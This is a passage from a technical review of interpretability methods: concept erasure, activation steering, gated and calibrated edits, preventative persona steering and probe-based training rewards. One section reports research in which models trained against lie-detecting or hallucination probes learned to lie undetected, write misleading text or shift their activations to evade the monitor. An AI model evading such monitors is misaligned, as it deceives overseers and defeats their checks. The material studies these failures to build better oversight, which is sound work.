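*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a single formula. It relies on a proof that a concept is undetectable by any linear classifier if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are enough to prevent detection because, for the usual (convex) measures of error, replacing each activation with its class mean never increases a linear classifier's average error. When the means are equal, this replacement gives the classifier the same input for every class, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

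Many edits would equalise the means. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, on average, among edits that are linear apart from a constant shift:

h ← h − A⁺PA(h − μ).

Here μ is the overall mean. The matrix A rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that covaries with the concept, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, LEACE removes just one direction.

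Using a smaller edit changed the conclusion about where BERT relies on parts of speech. To erase part-of-speech information, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, which would suggest that the model relies on parts of speech there, but LEACE had its largest effect at layer 11.

LEACE also changes the model's representations little enough that it can be applied at every layer in turn, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses part-of-speech information. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so a researcher with only that method would have overestimated the effect.

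The guarantee of linear erasure holds exactly only for the data used to compute the erasure formula, and only against linear classifiers. A language model's later layers are not linear and may recover what a linear probe cannot. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. A classifier can also relearn a bias after erasure. In a test on biographies, erasing gender cut the gap in how reliably a classifier recognised men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased activations raised it to 0.158.

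A concept can also be hidden in the data as a whole but remain readable within groups. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays that a hospital might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung. They used LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition, but classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

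He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the two labels are associated. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean activations with and without the diagnosis, and suppose that the tube makes no difference to either mean. If a share π₁ of patients with a tube have the diagnosis, and a share π₀ of those without one, then the mean activations of the two tube groups differ by

(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

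Erasing the tube from the data as a whole requires this to be zero. Since π₁ and π₀ differ, m₁ must equal m₀, so no linear trace of the diagnosis remains. The same trade-off could arise in an edit against sycophancy. If displeased users are right more often than others, erasing displeasure completely would also erase some evidence about who is right.

### Why a failed edit does not prove that a concept is unused

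Defenders of probes can reply that, because edits are imperfect, an edit that changes nothing may have missed the information the model uses. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) describes how this happens. A model may store two copies of a property and use one, while the probe reads the other. Editing the copy the probe reads then has no effect, although the model depends on the property.

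They found such redundancy in BERT. The first half of an activation contained an estimated 2.2 units of information about a word's place in the sentence structure, the second half contained 2.6, and the two together contained only 2.7, so most of the information was in both halves. They therefore trained "dropout probes", hiding a random part of the activation at each training step so that the probe had to use every copy of the information.

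Tucker and colleagues tested the probes on ambiguous sentences such as "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". If the man saw both the girl and the dog, the blank takes a plural verb; if he saw only the girl, it takes a singular one. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output indicated one structure or the other, then checked which verb BERT gave a higher probability. Edits with one standard type of probe had little or no effect, but edits with the same type of probe plus dropout shifted the verbs in the predicted direction. They also found an effect in a question-answering model where earlier work had found none, and they improved its performance by adding information about sentence structure as it ran.

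A model may hold several copies of a concept and use none of them, so a probe's accuracy still does not show that the model uses the concept. But an edit can miss some of the copies, so a failed edit counts against a concept only if the edit was a good one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores edits on completeness, how fully they change the target concept, and selectivity, which here means how well they leave other concepts alone. It combines the two as a harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), so an edit needs both to score well. For example, an edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so it scores zero.

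### What each side has to show

To show that a model ignores a readable concept, an experiment must remove the concept completely and find that the model's behaviour stays the same. A stronger probe must find no copy at the edited layer or in later layers, which might rebuild the concept, and few experiments meet this standard.

Anyone who proposes an edit as a substitute for retraining must show that it changes behaviour in the predicted direction, that the change is larger than a random edit of the same size produces, and that a correlated concept does not explain the change. Kumar and colleagues add a useful check for methods that remove concepts, which is to test whether the method leaves behaviour unchanged in a model known not to use the concept.

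Inference-Time Intervention meets part of this standard, because its edits did better on TruthfulQA than edits along random directions. But the benchmark's true and false answers also differ in style, so the gain does not show that the edits acted on truth.

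## The case for a limited role: detecting, gating and shaping training

A probe that is a poor guide to editing can still be a good detector. If its score reliably rises before a model gives a false or harmful answer, a developer can act on the score without knowing whether the model itself uses the information the probe detects. Proponents of the middle position therefore recommend using internal signals to decide when to act and to guide training, but they are more doubtful about a fixed edit as a permanent repair.

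*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, by the decisions and interventions it enables. This standard suits the position here. A finding is actionable if it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability such as accuracy or safety. It is more actionable when the action is more concrete and the evidence that it works is stronger. One example is routing, where a system uses signs of likely error to decide whether to return a model's answer or pass the question to another method.

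Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and want to see them beat prompting and small LoRA corrections. Some researchers reply that nobody can predict which findings will prove useful, so curiosity is a good enough reason to study models. Orgad and colleagues accept this for exploratory work. Their standard doesn't by itself favour a limited role, since they count steering as a useful action, but they describe precise repairs to a model's internals as "not yet fully practical".

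### Editing only when a condition holds

Gating applies an edit only when a probe or another signal indicates that it is needed. Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), a method from 2025, uses a yes-or-no gate. It compares an input's activations with a stored vector that represents the condition, and steers only if the two point in similar enough directions.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a sliding scale. Their method, DSAS, has five steps:

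1. Collect source sentences that show the unwanted behaviour, target sentences that show the wanted behaviour, and control sentences that the edit should leave alone. For toxicity, the researchers used 32 of each.
2. Build any standard edit T from the source and target sentences.
3. At each layer, average each source and control sentence's activations over its tokens, and compress the average to five numbers. Without the compression, a probe could separate so few sentences by chance.
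4. Train a logistic regression on these to tell source from control. Its output g(h) lies between 0 and 1.
5. While the model runs, replace each activation h with (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h).

If T is steering, which adds αv, the last formula simplifies to h + g(h)αv. With α = 4, the edit adds 3.6v at a token where g(h) = 0.9 and 0.2v at one where g(h) = 0.05.

The table shows the toxicity of the models' replies to prompts designed to provoke it. The researchers set each method to the strength that lowered toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%.

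| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference of means, no gate | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference of means with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI, no gate | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

Adding the DSAS gate helped in all six comparisons, but gating does not always improve steering. On Gemma, the CAST gate left three times as much toxicity as plain steering did.

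A gate also inherits its probe's errors. If the DSAS probe learns nothing, its output stays near 0.5 and every token gets about half the edit, which is ordinary steering at a lower strength. A confidently wrong probe would do more harm, by editing text that doesn't need it and missing text that does. Even a fairly accurate probe can fire mostly in the wrong places when the behaviour is rare. If one request in 100 is harmful, a gate that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly fires on 5% of harmless ones would fire on 90 harmful requests and 495 harmless ones out of 10,000.

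Missed cases limit what any repair can achieve. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In actual use, the system also had to find the claims itself, and it caught only 56% of the hallucinations at the chosen threshold, so no correction, however good, would have reached the other 44%.

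### Calibrated correction with the option to abstain

Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA) uses one probe to decide both whether to edit and how strongly. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, train the probe to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The prediction is w·h. MERA then looks for the smallest change v that brings the predicted error down to a threshold α. The shortest route runs straight along w, so the solution is

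v = ((α − w·h) / |w|²) w if w·h > α, and v = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the predicted error is 0.9, the threshold is 0.4 and |w|² is 0.25. Then v = −2w, which lowers the prediction by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, to the threshold. In the terms used earlier, this is a clamp that puts a ceiling on predicted error.

Lowering the prediction need not lower the real error, so the researchers choose α by measuring real accuracy. They try ten thresholds on a separate set of N labelled examples and keep the best one only if it raises accuracy by more than

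√(log(2K/δ) / 2N),

where K is the number of thresholds tried and δ is the accepted risk of mistaking luck for improvement. If none passes, MERA leaves the model unedited for the whole task. With ten thresholds, δ = 0.01 and 500 examples, the gain would have to exceed 8.7 percentage points, so the rule gives up many small real gains for safety.

Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned (IT) versions. The tasks were detecting spam, answering yes-or-no questions, classifying sentiment, and answering high-school and professional questions from MMLU. A positive score is the share of the possible improvement achieved. For example, a model that goes from 60% to 80% accuracy scores +0.5 because it makes half as many errors. A negative score is the share of the original accuracy lost.

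| Task | Llama 1B | Llama 1B IT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B IT | Qwen 3B | Qwen 3B IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.42 | +0.15 | +0.47 | +0.53 |
| Spam | +0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.83 | +0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 0 | +0.49 | +0.16 | 0 | +0.70 |
| MMLU, high school | 0 | +0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| MMLU, professional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |

For these results, the researchers took the model's answer from its probabilities at the end of the prompt. When they instead let the models generate text and took the first valid answer, MERA helped in 10 of the 30 cases rather than 14. Its result never fell below −0.01 in either test, whereas steering at a fixed strength with an ordinary classifier's weights sometimes reduced accuracy to zero.

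MERA is therefore conservative, and its large gains are mostly on simple classification tasks. On MMLU, where a wrong answer is more likely to reflect missing knowledge, it usually made no difference. Its statistical guarantee covers only new examples of the same kind as the calibration set. Hedström and colleagues warn that the edit might harm unrelated abilities, though they did not test for this.

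### Adding a trait during training so that the weights do not learn it

Preventative steering uses an edit to change what retraining teaches. The method comes from work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. It works as follows:

1. Prompt the model to answer questions with the trait and then without it, and use another model to filter the answers.
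2. Take the difference of means between the two sets as the persona vector v.
3. Fine-tune the model on data that might teach it the trait, adding εv to its activations throughout.
4. Remove the vector before deployment.

Adding the trait's vector during training is meant to keep the model from learning the trait. The reasoning is that training changes the weights only as far as this helps the model imitate the data. If the vector already supplies the malice in a malicious answer, training needs to change the weights less to produce it, and removing the vector afterwards should remove the malice too. In the original experiments, this suppressed unwanted traits that the training data would normally have produced, and largely preserved MMLU scores.

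*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more on other questions. Steering against hallucination after training brought hallucinations back to their original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, achieved the same reduction and kept accuracy at 79%.

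Independent tests have given less uniform results. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that displayed a trait, then had another model score how strongly their answers showed it, from 0 to 100. The edit's strength varied between rows.

| Trait in the training data | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preventative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice, moderate | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 1.3 |
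| Malice, intense | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Hallucination | Qwen3-4B | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Pirate speech | Qwen3-4B | 95.2 | 2.5 |

The failures on hallucination may partly reflect the set-up, since Grant and colleagues edited one layer and Chen and Arditi edited all of them. Stronger edits blocked malice almost completely but also blocked harmless lessons. When the malicious answers were all in capital letters, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to write 99% of its text in capitals, and preventative steering at medium strength cut this to 51%. Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that preventative steering can also change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

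Grant and colleagues also question the original explanation. If the vector accounted for the malice in the data, adding it should make the data easier to predict, but it did so only at low strengths. At the strength they mainly used, the prediction error rose from 3.70 to 3.97, yet the method protected the model better than at low strengths. They propose instead that a strong vector supplies more malice than the data contain, and training pushes the weights the other way to compensate. Consistent with this, after the vector was removed, the trained model's activations lay further from malice than the original model's.

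That account is also incomplete. In a separate experiment without the vector, Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the malice direction at every layer. The model still scored 89.6 for malice, compared with 90.0 without the deletion, so it must have learned the trait through other directions. Forcing the signal to point away from malice cut the score to 0.5, but doing this for more than one pass through the data made the model incoherent.

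Preventative steering leaves nothing to switch on or maintain after deployment, but it can only aid retraining, not replace it. A developer has to expect the trait before training begins and be able to edit activations throughout.

### Rewarding a model for a probe's score

A probe can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues did this to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B. When one probe flagged a claim, the model had to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two other probes, trained to imitate the grades of a stronger model with web search, scored the retractions and corrections. Training made those that scored highly more likely. Running the probes over 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimated that using the stronger model instead would have cost $344,000.

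The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the retrained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came from fixing flagged claims, and 35 from the effect of inserted corrections on what the model wrote next. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original model hallucinated roughly 31% less. Much of the benefit therefore came from detecting and acting on errors during generation, which fits the middle position well.

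A model trained against a probe may learn to score well on the probe without improving. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied this with a lie-detecting probe. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a true answer 1, and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share T of lies, lying earns 2 − 3T points on average, which is more than honesty earns only when T is below one third. A model can bring T below that level if it can find the kinds of lie the probe misses.

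When training let models try out their own answers, some ended up lying more than 85% of the time. A more accurate probe, or a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, produced honest models instead. When training used only ready-made answers, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the models had little chance to explore.

A model can get past a probe by writing text that the probe scores wrongly or by changing the activations that the probe reads. Prasad and colleagues blocked the second method by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. As *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) explains, the reward then depends only on the text, so the trained model can't raise it just by changing its own activations. The model could still write text that the probes score wrongly. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of this, but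 they accept that it might happen with longer training.

Researchers disagree about how much a probe penalty encourages a model's activations to drift away from what the probe can detect, when the probe reads the model being trained. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that activations drifted with or without a penalty, and that the penalty encouraged only misleading text. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that an ordinary penalty was enough to encourage both misleading text and drift. In its experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, the misleading text appeared before the activations shifted.

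Wong and colleagues had more success when they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This prevented the shift in activations, though not the misleading text. With a more sensitive threshold and easier problems, it reduced sycophancy in a medical chat task to the level of a model trained without any reward for agreeing with the patient. The same approach helped much less with invented facts in biographies. There the probe had caught 68% of the bad cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning, so its earlier accuracy was a poor predictor of how well it would work during reinforcement learning.

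## Why the best direction for reading a concept is not the best for changing it

When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B towards truthful answers, using their probes' weights as the steering direction worked less well than using the difference between the mean activations for truthful and untruthful answers. This is partly because a classifier becomes more accurate by cancelling noise, and the activations it uses to do so may have nothing to do with the concept.

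### How a probe cancels noise

Let Δμ be the difference of means and Σ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much each entry of the activation varies among examples of the same class and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. A direction w separates two classes well if their averages are far apart along w compared with the spread inside each class. The quantity to maximise is

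d = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

If both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same Σ, the AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the maximum, small changes to w no longer help, which requires Σw to be parallel to Δμ. The best probe is therefore

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

known as Fisher's linear discriminant. Logistic regression finds the same direction under these assumptions if it has enough data.

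Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first rises when the model gives in to its user, but it also rises when the conversation is formal. The second tracks formality alone. Let

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and Δμ = (1, 0).

The second entry has the same average in both classes, so it can't separate them by itself. But it shares most of its noise with the first entry, so a probe can use it to cancel much of that noise. Here Σ⁻¹Δμ = (5.26, −4.74), which is proportional to (1, −0.9), so the probe scores each text by the first entry minus 0.9 times the second. The class averages are still 1 apart on this score, while the variance within each class drops from 1 to 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.9² = 0.19.

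| Direction | d | AUROC | Change in first entry after a push of length 1 | Change in second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Best probe, along (1, −0.9) | 2.29 | 0.95 | 0.74 | −0.67 |

If the model's tendency to give in depends only on the first entry, pushing along the probe has 74% of the effect of pushing along Δμ and also makes the reply less formal. A push 1.35 times as long would restore the full effect but lower the second entry by 0.9.

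This result depends on what the later layers do. If they also subtracted 0.9 times the second entry from the first, a push of length 1 along the probe would change their output by 1.35, while the same push along Δμ would change it by 1. The algebra explains why the two directions differ, but finding which one changes a model's output more requires experiments.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers met the same problem when they tried to interpret classifiers trained on brain recordings. They distinguish a filter, the set of weights used to combine measurements to detect a signal, from a pattern, the way the measurements change when the signal is present. Multiplying a filter by the total covariance of the data, including the variation between classes, gives its pattern. With two equally common classes, the example above has a total covariance of [[1.25, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. Multiplying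 this by (1, −0.9) gives (0.44, 0), which has the same direction as Δμ.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested this distinction in *Navigating Neural Space*, using image classifiers and concepts they could control. They stamped a timestamp on some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and swapped body parts on computer-generated birds. They then found a true direction for each concept by comparing the activations for an image with and without the change. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on all three sets of images, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the weights of a classifier trained to detect the concept, but the classifier separated the images better. The test somewhat favours the difference of means, since the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. It still shows that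 a classifier can separate examples well when its weights point in a different direction from the change the concept produces.

### Testing the directions in between

Earlier comparisons mostly pitted one probe against one difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between the two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

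where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that makes full use of the covariance. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches Δμ. The added term also solves a practical problem, because an activation has thousands of entries and a matrix Σ estimated from fewer examples than that has no inverse. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. In the two-entry example τ is 1, so the direction is (1, −0.45) at λ = τ and (1, −0.08) at λ = 10τ.

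Sadeghi and Becker edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, they computed directions from labelled TruthfulQA answers and measured how much an edit raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most probable false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews and measured the shift from words such as "terrible" to words such as "great" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

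A direction could have a larger steering effect simply because it disturbs the model more, so they compared all directions at the same level of side effect. They ran each edit on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and measured how far it changed the model's next-token probabilities (as a Kullback–Leibler divergence). They then recorded the steering effect at the edit strength where this change reached a small set value. A direction that disturbed neutral text less could therefore be applied more strongly.

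Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. At Δμ, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which is much closer to Δμ. The best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probe was in all six combinations of model and concept.

The loss from steering with a probe varied widely. The table shows the effect of the direction at λ = τ, which is at or near the best probe, as a percentage of the effect of Δμ. In the original runs, the probe and the edit worked on different texts. For instance, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the edit acted on a prompt made from the first 24. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment with matched texts.

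| Concept | Model | Best AUROC, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, original texts | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

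On the original texts, the best directions for reading and for steering differed clearly for truthfulness but only weakly for sentiment. The best sentiment probes steered about as well as Δμ, and an intermediate direction beat Δμ by 27% to 56%. When the texts were matched, this advantage vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen, while the directions at λ = τ became much weaker than Δμ. The original sentiment result therefore seems to have come largely from the mismatch between texts.

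Gemma is an exception, because the direction at λ = τ had 130% of the effect of Δμ. It looked strong mainly because Δμ had become weak. The matched truthfulness prompt left out an instruction about how to answer, which reduced the effect of Δμ to about a third. Even here, steering worked best at λ = 3τ to 10τ, where the direction is closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection is.

Gemma also shows the most extreme difference between reading a concept and changing it. On the original texts, its difference-of-means direction barely detected either concept, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet editing with that direction changed the model's behaviour.

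The two-entry example suggests that if only the part of a push along Δμ matters, a direction's effect relative to that of Δμ should equal the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by how much harder the direction can be pushed within the side-effect limit. The cosine is 0.74 in the example, but only 0.25 to 0.46 for the real directions at the probe end, which could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. For truthfulness, this predicts 38% in Llama, 33% in Qwen and 33% in Gemma, against measured values of 21%, 25% and 64%. Predicted and measured effects correlate at 0.91 or higher along the family, but some of the predicted values are quite wrong, so the parts of a push that lie outside Δμ evidently matter too.

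The split appears across layers. In a sweep over ten depths, the best directions for steering were closer to Δμ than the best directions for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at the earliest Llama layer tested, where Δμ had almost no effect. Those 59 include four in which the ranges of near-best directions for detection and steering overlapped. Rotating activations towards a direction instead of adding it gave the same ordering in the four cases where the comparison was possible.

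The three models are fairly small, and the experiments measured shifts in probabilities, which need not change the answer a model gives. The closed-form family also only approximates the logistic-regression probes that most researchers train. The split was less clear for a third concept, whether a model can answer a factual question at all. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that nobody should reuse a probe direction for steering without checking how well it steers.

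### Why weights and displacements are different kinds of vector

A probe's weights turn an activation into a score, while a steering vector is a displacement from one activation to another, so the two aren't interchangeable even though both are lists of a few thousand numbers. If the first entry of every activation in a layer became ten times larger, the first entry of a steering vector would too, but the first probe weight would have to become ten times smaller to keep the score the same.

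The distinction matters when researchers transfer directions from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models on neutral text. The map from the first model to the second transfers a displacement, but transferring a probe requires the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. Probes transferred this way kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance detection performance of the receiving model's own probe. Probes transferred into Gemma by the rule for displacements kept at most 17%.

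Differences of means, transferred between models using their own rule, kept between 44% and 93% of their steering effect. Probes kept a larger share of their reading performance, measured by AUROC, in 11 of 12 comparisons, so models may be more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed. But AUROC understates losses near its maximum, and on a scale that corrects for this, probes did so in only 9 of the 12. Some of the steering loss may also come from the maps used for the transfer.

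Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call the practice of adding a probe's weights to an activation a "type mismatch" and propose a correction for a model's last layer. There the model computes the probability of token y from the dot product of the final activation h with a stored vector g for that token. Ordinary steering reaches a target probe score by the shortest route in activation space. Their method, dual steering, looks for the activation that reaches the target while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. In small steps, it repeatedly solves

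C Δh = εw,

where w is the probe, ε is a small number and C is the covariance of the token vectors g, weighted by their current probabilities. The matrix C converts the probe's weights into a displacement, and it has to be recomputed at each step because the probabilities change.

With a probe for the difference between male and female words, an ideal edit to the model's prediction after "He is my" would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone. Park and colleagues prove that dual steering changes the target concept while disturbing everything else as little as possible, provided that the vocabulary consists only of such pairs and neutral words, and that the probe gives the right probability for the concept at every point the edit reaches. In tests on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb endings and English versus French, it preserved unrelated predictions better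 than ordinary steering. On a model that matches images to captions, ordinary steering from "cat" to "dog" temporarily made a picture of both animals the top result, which dual steering avoided.

The correction has limits. When the model is almost certain of the next token, C contains too little variation for the equation to have a solution, so the method adds a small constant to C's diagonal. The experiments also cover only the last layer, whereas most edits act in the middle layers. Ordinary steering with a difference of means often did fairly well.

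### When the difference of means also fails

The difference of means is not always a good direction for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real places and things and about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000), and so did the difference of means. But adding the difference of means to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

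The choice of examples may explain part of this. The difference of means compared questions about invented things with questions about real ones, so it represents a property of the question. The edit was supposed to change how the model responded to that property, but the examples did not contrast refusals with invented answers. The sycophancy direction of Baez and colleagues did contrast giving in with holding firm.

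Galeone and colleagues also built directions from the model's output vocabulary. One pointed towards cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and separated real from invented things almost perfectly. Another, about 83 degrees away (cosine 0.12), pointed towards refusals such as "cannot". Pushing along the cautious direction lowered the share of invented answers only from about 70% to 40%. Turning this direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction worked better on a harder set of questions. The model then refused 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible invented names, while wrongly refusing 1.8% of questions about real things.

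Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the direction for reading a concept and the direction for changing it does not predict whether steering will work. When they built the two directions independently, the cosine between them was close to chance both for a behaviour they could steer easily (whether the model wraps JSON in code markers) and for one they could not. Many different directions can detect the same thing, so the angle to any one of them is little help in predicting the effect of steering. A useful prediction has to account for how the later layers respond to a change in the activations.

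### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive such a prediction. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by P, the total probability of the next tokens associated with that concept. For refusal, these might include "cannot" and "won't".

Suppose an edit adds a small vector v to an activation. The later layers turn this into changes in the logits, the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. To first order the changes are Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. A token becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the average:

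change in p(y) ≈ p(y) × [(Jv)(y) − average of Jv],

where the average gives each token a weight equal to its probability. Let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance between r and Jv, and any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

change in P ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

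The first factor, the capacity σ(Jv), measures how unevenly the push changes the logits. If the push has no effect on the logits, or raises them all by the same amount, the capacity is zero and the output stays the same.

Responsiveness is σ(r) = √(P(1 − P)), so it depends only on P, the concept's current probability. It peaks at 0.5 when P is one half and drops to 0.03 when P is one in a thousand. It is also low when the concept is nearly certain, because P cannot rise much further.

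Alignment is the correlation between r and Jv. It is positive if the push favours the concept's tokens over the alternatives, and negative if it favours the alternatives.

The same push can promote a concept in one text and suppress it in another. For example, suppose a model is choosing between three tokens, and only "cannot" expresses refusal. The starting probabilities are the same in both texts.

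| Token | Probability | Logit change in text A | Logit change in text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot" | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| "Sure" | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| "The" | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

In text A the capacity is 0.8, the responsiveness 0.4 and the alignment 1, so the probability of refusal rises at a rate of 0.32 per unit of push. In text B the push still raises the logit of "cannot", but it raises the logit of "Sure" more. The capacity is 0.5, the responsiveness 0.4 and the alignment −0.5, so the probability of refusal falls at a rate of 0.10 per unit of push. The logit changes differ between the texts because J depends on the activation, which depends on the text.

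### How much the context matters

Shafran and Geva measured the three factors for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took 16,000 passages from the web, added difference-of-means directions at various positions, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. When capacity was low and the other two factors were high, the edit lost 84% of its effect. Low responsiveness reduced the effect by 95%. When alignment was low, adding the concept's own direction could make the concept less likely.

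The formula is a product, so the effect should shrink when one factor does. The experiment shows that real edits follow the formula well enough for it to be useful, and that the factors vary widely in ordinary text.

Capacity was concentrated in very few directions. The output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 of several thousand dimensions, depending on the model, and the sensitive directions changed with the context. At equal length, differences of means typically had 26% more capacity than probe directions. Probes steer badly partly because they cancel noise, as in the two-entry example, and partly because some of their weight falls on directions that the later layers barely respond to. Wu and colleagues had seen the same gap in *AXBENCH*, where probes and differences of means detected concepts about equally well but steered differently.

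How much a model's output responds to edits limits what even a perfect direction can change. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that an edit added went to tokens already among the 2.5% most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern. If a model is almost certain to begin its reply with an apology, a moderate edit towards standing firm can do little to change that token, and an edit strong enough to change it may make the text less fluent.

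Shafran and Geva studied alignment by computing the most effective direction for each concept separately in each context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly at right angles. They were more alike in later layers, but their cosine similarity was still below 0.2 in most models. A direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the direction computed for that context.

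The effect of an edit also depends on its position. One experiment used a direction for "green" to make that word more likely to follow the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last token had the highest capacity, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Editing the earlier word had 3.2 times the predicted effect.

All this weakens the idea that one fixed vector works everywhere, though the measure of success is narrow. It counts particular tokens over a few positions and assumes a small edit. Sycophancy can take many forms that share no vocabulary, so a list of tokens would miss some of them.

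### Probes trained to steer

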